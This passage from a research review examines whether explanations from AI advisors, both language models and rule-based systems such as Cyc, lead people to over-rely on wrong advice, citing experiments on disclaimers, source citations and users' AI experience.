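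Mishra and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, an experiment on teams of people and AI, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct. In the other, a combined analysis of many experiments, AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further on average.

### Sources, contradictions and experience

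Some kinds of explanation seem to make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment with language models. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

Warnings have been less successful. In a trial from the same paper, 400 people answered questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting that marked uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. But they generally did not make people better at relying on the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, and some participants became more confident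 after making a poor choice.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could use both the system's explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who used the explanations more reported slightly greater reliance on the system, and those who used the evidence more reported slightly less. This is a correlation, and people who already distrusted the system may have checked the evidence more. Some participants treated faulty logic in an explanation as a sign that the system's decision was unreliable.

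The effect of an explanation can also depend on the reader's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw a suggestion from an AI system and could then change their minds. With a written explanation, people without AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. With bar charts, however, the experienced group switched to a wrong suggestion 59.0% of the time. The study grouped people by experience with AI, not knowledge of the subject, so it provides little evidence about how a physician would compare with a medical student.

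### Do these results apply to rule-based systems?

Most of the evidence on wrong advice comes from language models and other systems that learn from data. But people tend to find an answer more convincing when it comes with reasons, and this probably holds for rule-based systems too. Ye and Johnson's auditors became more accepting of a simulated expert system when it gave reasons. Mishra and colleagues' finding about agreement also suggests a risk for Cyc, which collects separate arguments for a conclusion. Two arguments that agree may look like independent confirmation even if they both rely on the same faulty rule.

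However, explanations may differ greatly in what they contain. When a language model gives wrong advice about a car, its explanation may not reveal what went wrong. A faithful trace of Mary's case includes the faulty rule, so an officer who knows the law can reject the answer. In this respect, checking a trace is more like Zhou and colleagues' task, in which the mistake was somewhere in the steps, than like judging the price of a car. The research Mishra and colleagues review suggests that how people rely on advice depends largely on whether they can verify it themselves.

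A trace can also lack warning signs that readers of other explanations use. A trace that correctly applies a false rule does not contradict itself, as a language model's explanation of a wrong answer sometimes does. If the rule is wrong because it lacks an exception, nothing in the trace shows the omission. Cyc records where its assertions came from, but a clerk's name and a date may help a reader less than a document that could show the answer is wrong.

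The people in these experiments also differ from many users of knowledge-based systems. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers, and most people in the later ontology studies had little or no experience with logic. Professionals took part in the older research, but the physicians said what they wanted and the auditors reported what they believed. None of these studies measured whether professionals catch more of a real rule-based system's mistakes when they can see its traces.

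Professionals might do considerably better than the car buyers, because they can compare each rule with what they know. But they might also gain less from explanations, because they could reject many wrong answers without them. A novice officer who has never learned that the benefit depends on contributions could follow every line of Mary's trace and still approve her claim.
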